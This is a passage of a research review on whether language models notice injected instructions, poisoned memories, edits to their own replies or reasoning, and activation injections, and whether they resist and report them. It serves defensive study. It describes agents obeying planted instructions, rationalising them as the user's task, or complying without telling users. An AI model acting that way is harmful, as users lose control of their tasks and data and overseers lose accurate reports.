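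GPT-4.1 obeyed injections despite being able to detect them. It missed about one injection in 800 when used as a detector, but when it ran as an agent with no detector, it carried out the attacker's task in 54.5% of scenarios for at least one of the four attacks. The two figures measure different things, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

The detector also missed only 2.3% of the new attack templates that an automated attacker evolved. However, Nasr and colleagues used stronger adaptive attacks to break most of the defences they tested, and they did not test this detector.

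Hostile text that doesn't look like an instruction is a harder test. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studied assistants that save information from emails and calendar invitations in a long-term memory. An attacker's email can put a false "fact" into that memory, such as a colleague's new address, and the assistant may act on it much later. The researchers wrote each attack both as a command and as a description or polite request. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, which they call ChatGPT, on both versions using the method from *PromptArmor*. It flagged 85% of the commands but only 6% of the descriptions and polite requests. A smaller Llama model trained specifically to detect injections flagged no attacks in either version.

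GPT-5.4-mini is newer than any model Shi and colleagues tested, so the detector's age doesn't explain the 6%. The detector seems to have checked for an authoritative tone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar weakness in Meta's injection classifiers, which could hardly distinguish a false claim of authority from a neutral remark.

In another test, Torres and colleagues found that better screening questions helped, but only with the more capable models. They had a model score each candidate memory on a seven-point checklist before the assistant saved it, including how far to trust the source and whether the content could change the assistant's behaviour. An average of 15% of the descriptive attacks got through with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash as scorers, compared with 77% with Llama 3.1 8B.

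This supports the idea that capability helps, with two qualifications. The four models differ in developer as well as capability, and the researchers ran Llama in compressed form. A model can also follow the checklist without recognising a lie, by rejecting a message because it is consequential and comes from an outsider, so it might also reject a message from a supplier who really has changed address.

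### Changes to a model's own words

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each one based on the text so far. Someone who controls the software can change what the model has already written before it continues. Attackers insert text into a model's side of the conversation to get past its refusals, and safety researchers do the same to see how a model behaves in situations it would rarely reach on its own.

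*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models, with roughly 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, on tampering that was about as blatant as possible. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Each model answered 100 simple factual questions once with each of 101 replacement words, for a total of 10,100 trials per model. The program never altered the questions, and the models weren't told to expect anything odd.

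One measurement was surprisal, calculated like loss but for each token that the model itself writes:

s = −ln p(token | everything before it)

Cetoli averaged surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement and subtracted the average for an untouched answer to the same question. Surprisal was higher after a replacement in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54. The models always chose their most likely token, so the increase means that they became less sure of that choice. On average, its probability fell by between 6% and 42%.

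The other measurement used the models' written replies. For each reply, three AI judges decided by majority vote whether the model remarked that a word was out of place, whether it still answered correctly, whether it became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and whether it said that a word had been swapped. The table shows ten of the 19 models.

| Model | Remarked on the odd word | Still gave the correct answer | Rise in surprisal |
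|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 43% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 38% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 44% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5% | 17% | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2% | 27% | 0.13 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2% | 38% | 0.15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9% | 47% | 0.10 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 28% | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 12% | 0.54 |

Across the 19 models, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on the odd word, depending on the model, and between 62% and 97% were disrupted in some way. Overall, fewer than one reply in 1,000 stated that a word had been swapped, and no model did so in more than 1.3% of its replies. Replies that remarked on the odd word usually gave a false but innocent explanation for it. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had put "scarf" in as a joke, and Qwen2.5-14B attributed the word to a typing mistake in the user's question.

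Cetoli found no clear link with size. The published figures give a correlation of about +0.2 between the share of replies that remarked on the word and the logarithm of the parameter count, which could easily be chance with 19 models. Model family mattered much more. The five models that commented most were all Qwen2.5 models or DeepSeek models built on them. Among Qwen models of around 30 billion parameters, the rate fell from 33% to 11% to 5% with newer generations, the opposite of what we would expect if capability helped.

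Larger size may have helped some models recover without comment. In the Gemma 4 series, the share of replies that still gave the correct answer rose from 27% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest, with one small dip. But in Qwen2.5, that share fell from 48% to 38% as size increased.

The rise in surprisal is weak evidence of noticing. Any program that predicts text will do worse after a nonsensical word, whoever wrote that word. Words after "the" are often nouns, which tend to be harder to predict than the average word, so some of the smaller increases might appear without tampering. The models with the largest increases were also not the ones that commented most.

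Almost no replies identified the swap, which may be partly due to the test's design. The program kept replacing "the" while models tried to describe what had gone wrong, which garbled several explanations. The models also ran in their default configuration, often compressed, and none was among the most capable available.

Reasoning models often check their own steps, which might make them better at detecting manipulation. In *Current LLMs Seem to Rarely Detect CoT Tampering*, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) edited the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B produced on maths problems. According to the summary by Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, the models rarely flagged the edits but were more likely to notice those that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

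Napa and colleagues tested four strong open models more systematically: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They altered half of the models' reasoning traces, so guessing whether a trace had been altered would be right 50% of the time. The models did no better than guessing unless they were warned that someone might have changed the reasoning. Even then they did only slightly better, and in many tests the improvement could have been chance. On two of the three sets of questions, most results were no better than guessing even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning.

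The models were about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own. If they had special knowledge of their own thinking, they should have done better on their own. They seem instead to have noticed reasoning that looked wrong, as any careful reader might. When the researchers said they had inserted an irrelevant step and asked where it was, the models found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. For a deleted or reworded step, the rate was in the low single digits. No model was consistently the best, but all four are highly capable, so this comparison could easily miss an effect of capability.

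Companies rarely let outsiders edit the hidden reasoning of their best models, but some allow changes to the visible reply. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used such changes to test eight models, including three from Anthropic. They asked each model to choose between pairs such as independent and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text in which the model appeared to argue for one option, often the one it didn't prefer. Afterwards, they asked the model whether someone had tampered with its earlier words.

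Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that went against its preferences, depending on where they appeared. It never falsely accused the researchers of tampering. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost nothing.

These rates are probably too low, because the models had to answer at once. When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason first, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of tampered texts it caught and the share of untouched texts it cleared, so guessing gives 50%.)

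Greater capability may explain the split between the two groups, since Gemini 3 Flash succeeded where its predecessor failed, but three of the four successful models are from one developer, and the questions differed between models because their preferences did. The Claude models also relied heavily on style. When another model reworded the inserted text, the odds of detection rose nearly fivefold for Opus 4.5 and more than twentyfold for Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash showed no such effect. A careful attacker could therefore evade some of this detection by imitating the model's style.

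Longer transcripts give more reason for caution. When Wang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 coding work, it almost always denied having done it, even for most of the successful work that was its own. A test using only other models' work would have made it look excellent at detecting tampering. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by accident.

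A cleaner test of 14 models used ordinary conversations in which single turns had been replaced. Opus 4.6 was the best at telling replaced turns from original ones, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when the models were simply asked to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned that anything was wrong, and they rarely did.

### Changes to internal activations

In all of these tests, a model could detect tampering by reading the text, as an outside observer would. To find out whether it can detect anything inside itself, researchers need to change its internal state without changing the text. Because they know exactly what they changed, they can check the model's report against it. Few attackers could change the internal state of a model that a company runs on its own servers.

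The standard method is concept injection. It changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes to the next. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the main version, which works as follows:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record the activations at one layer just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for many other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the concept.
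2. In a new conversation, explain that researchers may inject a thought into the model's activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, add the vector to its activations at that layer. If h is the original activation, v the vector and α the strength of the injection, the new activation is h + αv.
4. Run the same conversation without an injection, to see how often the model claims to detect something that isn't there.
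5. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought, identifies the concept correctly, and does so before it has written the word itself.

The last condition matters because a strong injection makes a model start talking about the concept. A model that writes "dust" for no apparent reason and then remarks that this is odd is only reacting to its own output.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models reported one. A weak injection usually went unnoticed, while a very strong one took over the model's answer. Opus 4.1 succeeded more often with abstract nouns, such as "justice" or "betrayal", than with other words.

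The two most capable models did best, but among the other seven, success did not closely follow capability, partly because of how the models were trained. Some of the older models were reluctant to discuss their internal states, and versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse less did better. Models that had only been through pretraining couldn't do the task, because they reported injections about as often when there were none as when there was one.

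In a related experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on how odd the word looked. This effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Someone who changes the activations as well as the words can also fool this kind of internal check.

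All of these results depended on telling the model what to look for. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of its 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

### Whether the models are only saying "yes" more often

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The model would then seem to detect injections without sensing them. Trials without an injection can't rule this out, because they would also lack the push towards "yes".

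In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens in Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a detection whenever an injection raised the model's score for "YES" relative to its score for "NO". By this measure, the model detected the strongest injections into its first layer 97.3% of the time. As a control, they repeated the injections while asking questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The average shift in relative score was 3.19 in the detection test and 3.22 in the control. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.999.

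So the apparent detection had nothing to do with the question. The 97.3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model would typically still have answered "no". Without an injection, the score for "YES" was 3.96 lower than the score for "NO", and a shift of 3.19 still leaves it 0.77 lower.

Hahami and colleagues then asked questions where a general push towards "yes" wouldn't help the model. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when they injected the concept after the early layers. Injecting a concept in the early layers may be much like changing the words the model reads, so picking out the affected sentence could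 be closer to spotting strange text than to introspection.

Lindsey had run the same kind of control on Opus 4.1 and found the opposite. At the strength used in the main tests, injecting concepts did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Either larger models have an ability that Llama 3.1 8B lacks, or their answers are harder to shift when the correct answer is plainly "no". Opus 4.1 also named the injected concept. A push towards "yes" can't explain that by itself, but injecting a concept also makes its name more likely, so a model pushed into saying "yes" might well then give the right name.

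*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports more direct evidence about how detection works, mainly from Gemma 3 27B. The researchers took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected the difference between their vectors as both A − B and B − A. Both vectors caused detection 23.3% of the time for pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, compared with 3.2% for pairs that it rarely detected. Opposite vectors could not both cause detection if it were a push along a single "yes" direction. The researchers also traced part of the mechanism, finding that some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress others that would otherwise produce the answer "no".

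This counts against a single "yes" direction, but not against every version of the objection. Any large disturbance might weaken a model's habit of saying "no" to uncertain questions. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, and removed it before asking about the injection. When the model had a document explaining how it might detect such a change, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Injection barely changed the model's answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several versions of the test, those answers shifted more than the answers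 about injection.

The better evidence is that the model's internal signals also held information about which concept had been injected. In the most favourable version of the test, the model chose among nine concepts and identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Random disturbance would not produce that pattern, although injecting a concept may again have made the model more likely to choose that concept's name.

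A model's detection rate depends so much on wording and training that a single figure means little. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test, the probability of "yes" after an injection was only 0.3% without the explanatory document, although a signal was present in the middle layers and faded before the output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the internal direction associated with refusals in Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The paper also follows OLMo-3.1-32B through its training. The model could not tell whether an injection had occurred after pretraining, or after learning to imitate good answers, but gained this ability when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

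This makes comparisons between sizes hard to interpret. Qwen3-235B detected more injections than Gemma 3 27B and kept that ability when it had to answer in a rigid format, but the two models come from different developers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested two larger models. With the explanatory document, Qwen2.5-72B had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 69.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which is specialised for coding. Llama 3.3 70B's balanced accuracy fell from 75.2% without the document to 37.9% with it, which is worse than guessing.

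### Behaviour that training has added

To detect a backdoor before its trigger appears, a model would need to know something about its own dispositions.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found in *Tell Me About Yourself* that models can sometimes detect changes that fine-tuning has made to their behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two options or writing insecure code. The training data never described the behaviour, but the model could describe it when asked. The researchers also gave models backdoors and asked them whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the input. Even with no trigger present, backdoored models were more likely than comparison models to say that it did. But by default they could not state the trigger, which is what a developer would most want to know.

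These experiments used capable models, mainly GPT-4o, and didn't compare a range of sizes. The behaviour was also the main thing the fine-tuning taught, whereas a real backdoor might come from a tiny share of the training data, and a model could know much less about it.

A model can also be right that it has been altered but wrong about how. In one version of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test, the intervention changed the model's activations, but the prompt said that the researchers might have changed its weights through fine-tuning. With the explanatory document, the model was correct about whether an intervention had occurred 84% of the time, compared with 70% when the prompt described the method accurately. The model could apparently tell that something was different, but not what. A model's report that training has altered it is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't establish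 that training was the cause.

### Where detection improves with capability

Detection improves strongly with capability only for hostile text, and mainly for attacks that look like commands. Errors fell steeply from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, and from GPT-3.5 to its successors. Jia and colleagues' comparison of stronger and cheaper monitors also suggests this trend.

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models are better at detecting changes to their own words. Some recent proprietary models detect insertions that older and smaller ones miss, but there is no trend among the 19 open models in *Sleight of Word*. The most capable Claude models tested were also the best at detecting injected concepts, though differences in training could account for much of that. Nobody has yet published a good comparison of how well models of different sizes report their own backdoors.

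## Whether a model that notices manipulation resists it and reports it

In the detection tests, GPT-4.1 spotted almost every injection when its only job was to look for them, yet it often obeyed them when it ran as an agent. Protecting a user requires three things, and a model can do any of them without the others. It has to represent the attack (its activations differ when an attack is present), decline to follow the planted instruction, and tell the user, who otherwise won't know that anyone tried.

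### Between representing an attack and declining it

Some of the gap between noticing manipulation and resisting it is visible inside the model. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They told each model to act as a customer-service assistant that discusses only its company's products, then sent it messages telling it to abandon that role. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and obeyed 28% of the attacks.

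They used two methods. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations at one layer. If it can tell attacks from ordinary messages, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not be using it. To find out whether a layer affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Wen and colleagues did this with activation patching:

1. Take runs in which the model resisted an attack, and average the activations at one layer, at the last token of the prompt.
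2. Run a prompt that the model obeys, and replace the activations at the same place with that average.
3. Let the model continue. The share of runs in which it now resists is the flip rate.

The probe was at least 80% accurate at every layer, including the first. But patching layer 16 flipped only 15.5% of runs, while patching layer 24 flipped 90.5%. In all five models, patching had little effect in roughly the first 40% of layers and worked best somewhere between 63% and 91% of the way through.

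A patch could also work just by disrupting the model, so the researchers tested prompts that Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted. Patching in the average from resistant runs raised the chance of resisting from 57% to 93%. The average from compliant runs left it nearly unchanged at 54%, and a random change of the same size cut it to 15%.

Early layers can encode an attack because they mostly process the words themselves, and attacks use different words from customers' questions. On attacks with letters replaced by similar-looking digits, a detector at layer 1 caught only 13.3%, while one at layer 24 caught them all. The early signal therefore seems to reflect suspicious vocabulary more than recognition of an attack. Understanding a request and recognising that it conflicts with the model's assigned role probably takes more layers.

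The method may exaggerate the contrast, though, because patching changes the activations only at the last token. Later layers can still use information from the attack's own tokens, which can undo an early patch. Replacing only the output of layer 24's attention flipped 21.4% of runs, as did replacing only the output of its other main component, so most of the signal had come from earlier layers and the model doesn't make its decision at layer 24.

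*Readable Before Actionable* describes the same gap, using a probe that can't rely on vocabulary because the same command, such as one to add two numbers, appears either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. Quotation marks vary independently of the command's role. In the strictest test, the researchers trained the probe on prompts in which quotation marks went with one role and tested it on prompts in which they went with the other. Its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.924, compared with 0.508 for a classifier that saw only surface features such as length and punctuation. The model's activations therefore carry information about whether a command is an instruction or data.

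The researchers then changed only that part of the activations. Let d be a vector of length 1 that points from the average activation for data to the average for instructions. If h is the original activation and h* comes from another prompt, the edited activation is:

h′ = h + d · ⟨d, h* − h⟩

The term in angle brackets is the difference between the two activations along d, so the edit changes h only in that direction. Each pair of prompts contained a weather question and a request for a calculation. In this 28-layer model, the edit never changed which tool the model chose when applied at any tested layer up to layer 16. It changed the choice in 82% of pairs when applied at layer 18 and in 98% at layer 22.

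But both prompts in each pair were genuine requests, so the edit did not turn an instruction into data. The result shows that editing along this direction can change which tool the model chooses, but not that the model normally uses the direction to determine whose instructions to follow. Editing along the same direction barely changed the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo's simulated Slack tasks, which was 33.8% compared with 34.6% for the unedited model. Editing along a direction learned from hijacked and resisted Slack runs cut the rate to 21.2%. The signal that a probe reads most easily may therefore not be the one that has to change to stop an attack.

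The two papers report different results for agents. Wen and colleagues found that a probe could detect attacks on Mistral-7B agents perfectly from the first layer, but that patching a single token worked no better than a random change. In *Readable Before Actionable*, editing one position in Qwen2.5-7B cut the success rate of a set of AgentDojo attacks from 84.4% to 31.3%. The papers used different models and methods, and Mistral-7B had obeyed only 46 attacks, so the difference in results may not mean much.

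The papers agree that a single edit has less effect as the work gets longer. *Readable Before Actionable* reports that with layer 24 edited instead, attacks succeeded in 25.0% of runs at the first step but 84.1% at the third step or later. Wen and colleagues found that letting Qwen3-4B reason first cut its highest flip rate to 21%, which fits the evidence that reasoning agents often decide whether to obey while they reason. Even without reasoning, the highest flip rate was only about 12% on more varied attacks from two public collections. The sharp late transition may therefore occur mostly in short exchanges with formulaic attacks.

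### What agents write as they comply

An agent that notices an attack but obeys it anyway might say so as it works. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, looked for such comments in AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their 576 attacks hijacked an agent running on Qwen2.5-14B 97.4% of the time. The agent showed clear verbal resistance before complying, such as calling the text suspicious, in only 6.2% of the hijacked runs. In 66.1% it complied without any sign of hesitation, and in 10.9% it rationalised the planted instruction, for instance as part of the user's task.

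These figures leave out runs in which the agent objected and then refused, but that hardly matters because only 15 attacks failed. Even if the agent had objected in all 15, it would have objected in less than 9% of runs overall. The larger problem is that Zhu and colleagues classified the runs by searching for key phrases, which would miss objections worded in unexpected ways.

An agent may detect an attack without writing anything about it. Uncertainty about the next token was higher in hijacked runs than in normal runs, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as hidden hesitation. But unusual text could raise uncertainty by itself, as it could in the swapped-word tests.

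Larger models did not consistently object more. Across nine open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the share of hijacked runs with verbal resistance ranged from 4.5% to 8.8%. It rose with size in Qwen2.5, from 6.2% at 14 billion parameters to 8.8% at 32 billion, but fell in Qwen3, from 7.1% at 4 billion to 4.5% at 14 billion. This measure covers only hijacked runs, so it may miss the clearest objections from the largest Qwen3 model, which resisted 18% of the attacks, compared with 4% for the smallest.

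### Resisting without recognising the attack

An agent may not follow a planted instruction because it rejected the source as having no authority, because it passed over the instruction as irrelevant, or because it never read it. All three count as failed attacks, but they are different evidence about how the agent will handle the next attack.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tried to separate attacks that the agent resisted from those it never reached. Across 20 office tasks, the study placed an instruction in the result of the agent's first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. GPT-4o-mini obeyed in 12 of 20 runs when the instruction came first, 4 when it came second, 2 when it came third, and none after that. The number fell partly because the agent often finished before reaching the instruction, as it did in 13 of 20 runs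 at each of the second and third positions. By Rashidi's count, among runs that reached the instruction, the agent obeyed in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the injected instruction. When the instruction was in the first tool result, the model made no tool calls in 9 of the 20 runs, so it can't have seen the attack in those runs. Rashidi classifies the other 11 as resistance.

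"Resistance" here means only that the agent made enough tool calls to reach the planted instruction and did not carry it out. Agents sometimes call tools in an unexpected order, so an agent counted as resisting may never have seen the instruction. The measure also doesn't show why an agent didn't follow it. In one run, the planted instruction was to change access permissions. Haiku left them alone and reported that the audit was complete and needed no immediate action, without mentioning the attack. Rashidi writes that the model rejected the instruction, but it would have behaved the same way if it had overlooked it.

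Researchers can vary how well the planted text fits the task to test whether a model rejects it because of its source or merely skips it as irrelevant. A model that rejects text because of its source should still do so when the text fits the task, while a model that merely skips irrelevant material will follow it.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that plant a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand, in an assistant's long-term memory. Once the false memory was in the model's context, six models used it in 0% to 6% of conversations on unrelated topics but in 42% to 85% of those on related ones. In agent tasks, the ranges were 6% to 17% for unrelated tasks and 60% to 89% for related ones. Most of the apparent resistance in unrelated conversations therefore came from the memory being irrelevant. A planted memory is a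 harsher test than a manipulative web page, though, because assistants are supposed to rely on what they remember about the user.

### Resisting without telling the user

Pulipaka and colleagues also examined the earlier stage, when a document contains text meant to make the assistant save the false memory. They used a simple attack, written as a fake user review, and a stronger one that AI models had refined. When the assistant saved nothing, a language model classified its reply. "Refused" means the assistant openly rejected the request or said the content was untrusted, and "ignored" means it answered the user's question without taking up the false claim. The table covers attempts to plant preferences, beliefs or personal details, and attempts to plant instructions for later actions.

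| Model | Personal memories: refused | Personal memories: ignored | Action memories: refused | Action memories: ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 94.5% | 3.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.9% | 57.7% | 61.2% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 90.5% | 3.2% | 95.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.8% | 87.7% | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6% | 81.3% | 14.6% | 73.8% |

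In most of the remaining cases, the assistant repeated the false claim as if it were true but did not save it.

A model that doesn't report an attack may still have noticed it. In its reasoning, GPT-5.5 identified a prompt injection and decided just to answer the user's question, while Kimi K2.6 noted a suspicious instruction at the end of the document. Neither told the user. However, in both runs the software had marked the document as untrusted and told the model not to save memories from it, which made the attack much easier to recognise. Pulipaka and colleagues quote one example from each model, so it is unclear how often a model that reports nothing has noticed the attack. The rates in the table come from runs without those warnings.

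Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned users about attacks even without such a defence. When it complied, it typically opened with "Memory saved!" and moved on to the user's question, which told the user that it had stored something but not that a stranger had asked it to. Claude silently ignored 57.7% of the failed attempts to plant personal memories, more than it refused, so the "binary pattern" of open refusal or immediate compliance that Pulipaka and colleagues describe doesn't fit their own figures. The stronger attack got Claude to save 64.2% of the personal memories but only 6.5% of those about actions.

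The table isn't a perfectly fair comparison. The stronger attack almost always succeeded in planting personal memories with GPT-5.5, so nearly all the failed attacks on that model used the fake review, while about a quarter of those on Claude used the stronger attack. But even if Claude had openly refused in every one of its stronger-attack cases, it would still have openly refused at least 21% of the fake reviews, far more than GPT-5.5 did. The researchers also gave each company's model a reconstruction of its own product's system prompt where they could, and Claude's warned that stored memories might be malicious, so some of Claude's openness may come from its prompt and not its training.

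Claude was also more open than the other models after a false memory was in place. Of the 134 cases in which an agent running on Claude did not act on the memory, it refused explicitly in 49 (37%). The rates for the other models ranged from 1% to 11%.

### Whether silence is a failure when the attack fails

Ignoring an attack prevents immediate harm, but Pulipaka and colleagues argue that failing to warn the user is still risky, because the instruction stays in the document, conversation or memory, where a later request could make it relevant. Their results show that relevance matters a lot. A user who gets no warning may also keep trusting the source, or forward the document to a colleague whose assistant obeys the instruction, and the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

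Constant warnings would also cause problems. If one text in 10,000 contained an injection, GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate of 0.56% would produce about 56 false warnings for every real attack, and most users would soon stop reading them. For text that an agent reads once and discards, logging the suspicion for security staff may be enough. Interrupting the user makes more sense when the text contains a harmful request or an attempt to change the assistant's memory.

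An agent should also report an attack without abandoning the task, which agents in *INFUSE* often did when they identified an injection. An agent that passed over an injected instruction without noticing it has nothing to report, so asking it to be more open with the user wouldn't help.

### What training and capability change

Training can make a model more likely to decline attacks that it can already distinguish internally from ordinary messages. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B before and after the fine-tuning that made it an assistant. A probe at the first layer separated attacks from ordinary messages perfectly in both versions, but the model obeyed 65% of attacks before tuning and 28% afterwards. Tuning evidently changed how the model used information it already had. This is one small model, and the probe's perfect score before tuning left no room for improvement. Still, the result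 is consistent with the larger reductions in obeyed attacks that developers have achieved by training models specifically against injections.

Some of that training could make models less likely to report attacks. In OpenAI's original instruction-hierarchy method, the model often learned to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting instruction. A model that learned this perfectly would resist every such attack without mentioning it. A developer could also reward warnings and penalise false alarms, since it knows which of its simulated documents contain attacks. Claude's higher rate of open refusals suggests that developers can influence this behaviour, but Pulipaka and colleagues did not train any model to report attacks, so they can't show how much training would increase reporting.

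Very little of this evidence shows what greater capability would change. Wen and colleagues covered several model sizes, but they tested whether late layers control obedience in each model, not whether larger models more often act on what they represent. The interventions in *Readable Before Actionable* used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and Rashidi compared two small commercial models from different companies. The six models in *Hidden in Memory* are much more capable, but they come from five developers. The only two from the same developer are GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 openly refused 2 of 478 failed attempts to plant personal memories, compared with 16 of 488 for GPT-5.4.

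## How to measure both and judge safety as models grow

Most studies measure either how often models obey attacks or how well they notice them. The two kinds of study use different models and attacks, so their results can't show whether obeying and noticing change together. A study could test this by running the same models through the same attacks and recording both what each model did and what it told the user.

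### Designing the study

Researchers would test two groups of models. The first would be open model families in which every size was trained the same way, so the models differ mainly in size. Researchers could then give each model the same training against prompt injections and retest it to see whether larger models learn more from that training. The second group would be successive releases from several developers, which would extend the range to the most capable models, though their training methods are mostly secret.

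So that differences between developers don't look like effects of capability, the analysis would give each family its own baseline:

logit(compliance rate) = family baseline + b × capability

Here b depends only on comparisons between models in the same family. It still can't fully separate the effect of capability from that of training, because a developer's newest model is usually both more capable and more recently trained to resist attacks.

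For the capability score, one benchmark is a noisy choice. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined 12 benchmarks for 26 chat models. They made a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found PC₁, the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differed most:

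capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores. Those benchmarks are too easy for current models, so a new study would need harder ones, including agent tasks that use the same software as the attacks. The score has to exclude the attack results, because including them would itself create a correlation between the two.

Each model would then go through the same steps:

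1. Run every task without an attack, as *INFUSE* does, and again with harmless text in the place where the attack will go.
2. Run a fixed set of attacks several times each. The attacks should not come mainly from tests of one of the models being compared. Anthropic notes that models targeted in a red-teaming competition usually do worse on the attacks collected there, because participants tailored the attacks to them.
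3. Freeze the model and let an adaptive attacker practise against it, with the same budget for every model. Record how often the attacker has succeeded after one attempt, ten attempts and 100.
4. Save the agent's reply to the user. Then, on a copy of the conversation, ask the agent whether anything it read tried to influence it. Using a copy keeps the question from changing the run.
5. Repeat the attacks with external safeguards switched on, and log which model answered each request.

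The last step matters because safeguards can hide large differences between models. In the browser test that Anthropic reported in July, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in "auto mode", which combines injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. This is the perfect result that The Decoder reported for Opus 5. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5, far less often than against Mythos 5 but about four times as often as against Sonnet 5. Since Sonnet 5 is less capable than Opus 5, the results without safeguards don't support the idea that capability helps models resist attacks.

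### Complied or resisted, reported or silent

Every attacked run falls into one of four groups:

| | Reported | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | The user learns of the attack and may be able to undo the damage | The user has no warning |
| Resisted | The user learns of the attack and no harm is done | No harm is done, but the planted text may stay where it is |

Here, an agent "complied" if it took at least one step towards the attacker's goal. The study should record separately whether it achieved that goal. The agent "reported" if it told the user in its reply that the planted instruction came from someone else. The study should also keep a separate count of replies that disclose the action but not the manipulation.

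Suppose a small and a large model each face the same 1,000 attacks, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Complied and reported | 30 | 2 |
| Complied and silent | 270 | 48 |
| Resisted and reported | 70 | 475 |
| Resisted and silent | 630 | 475 |

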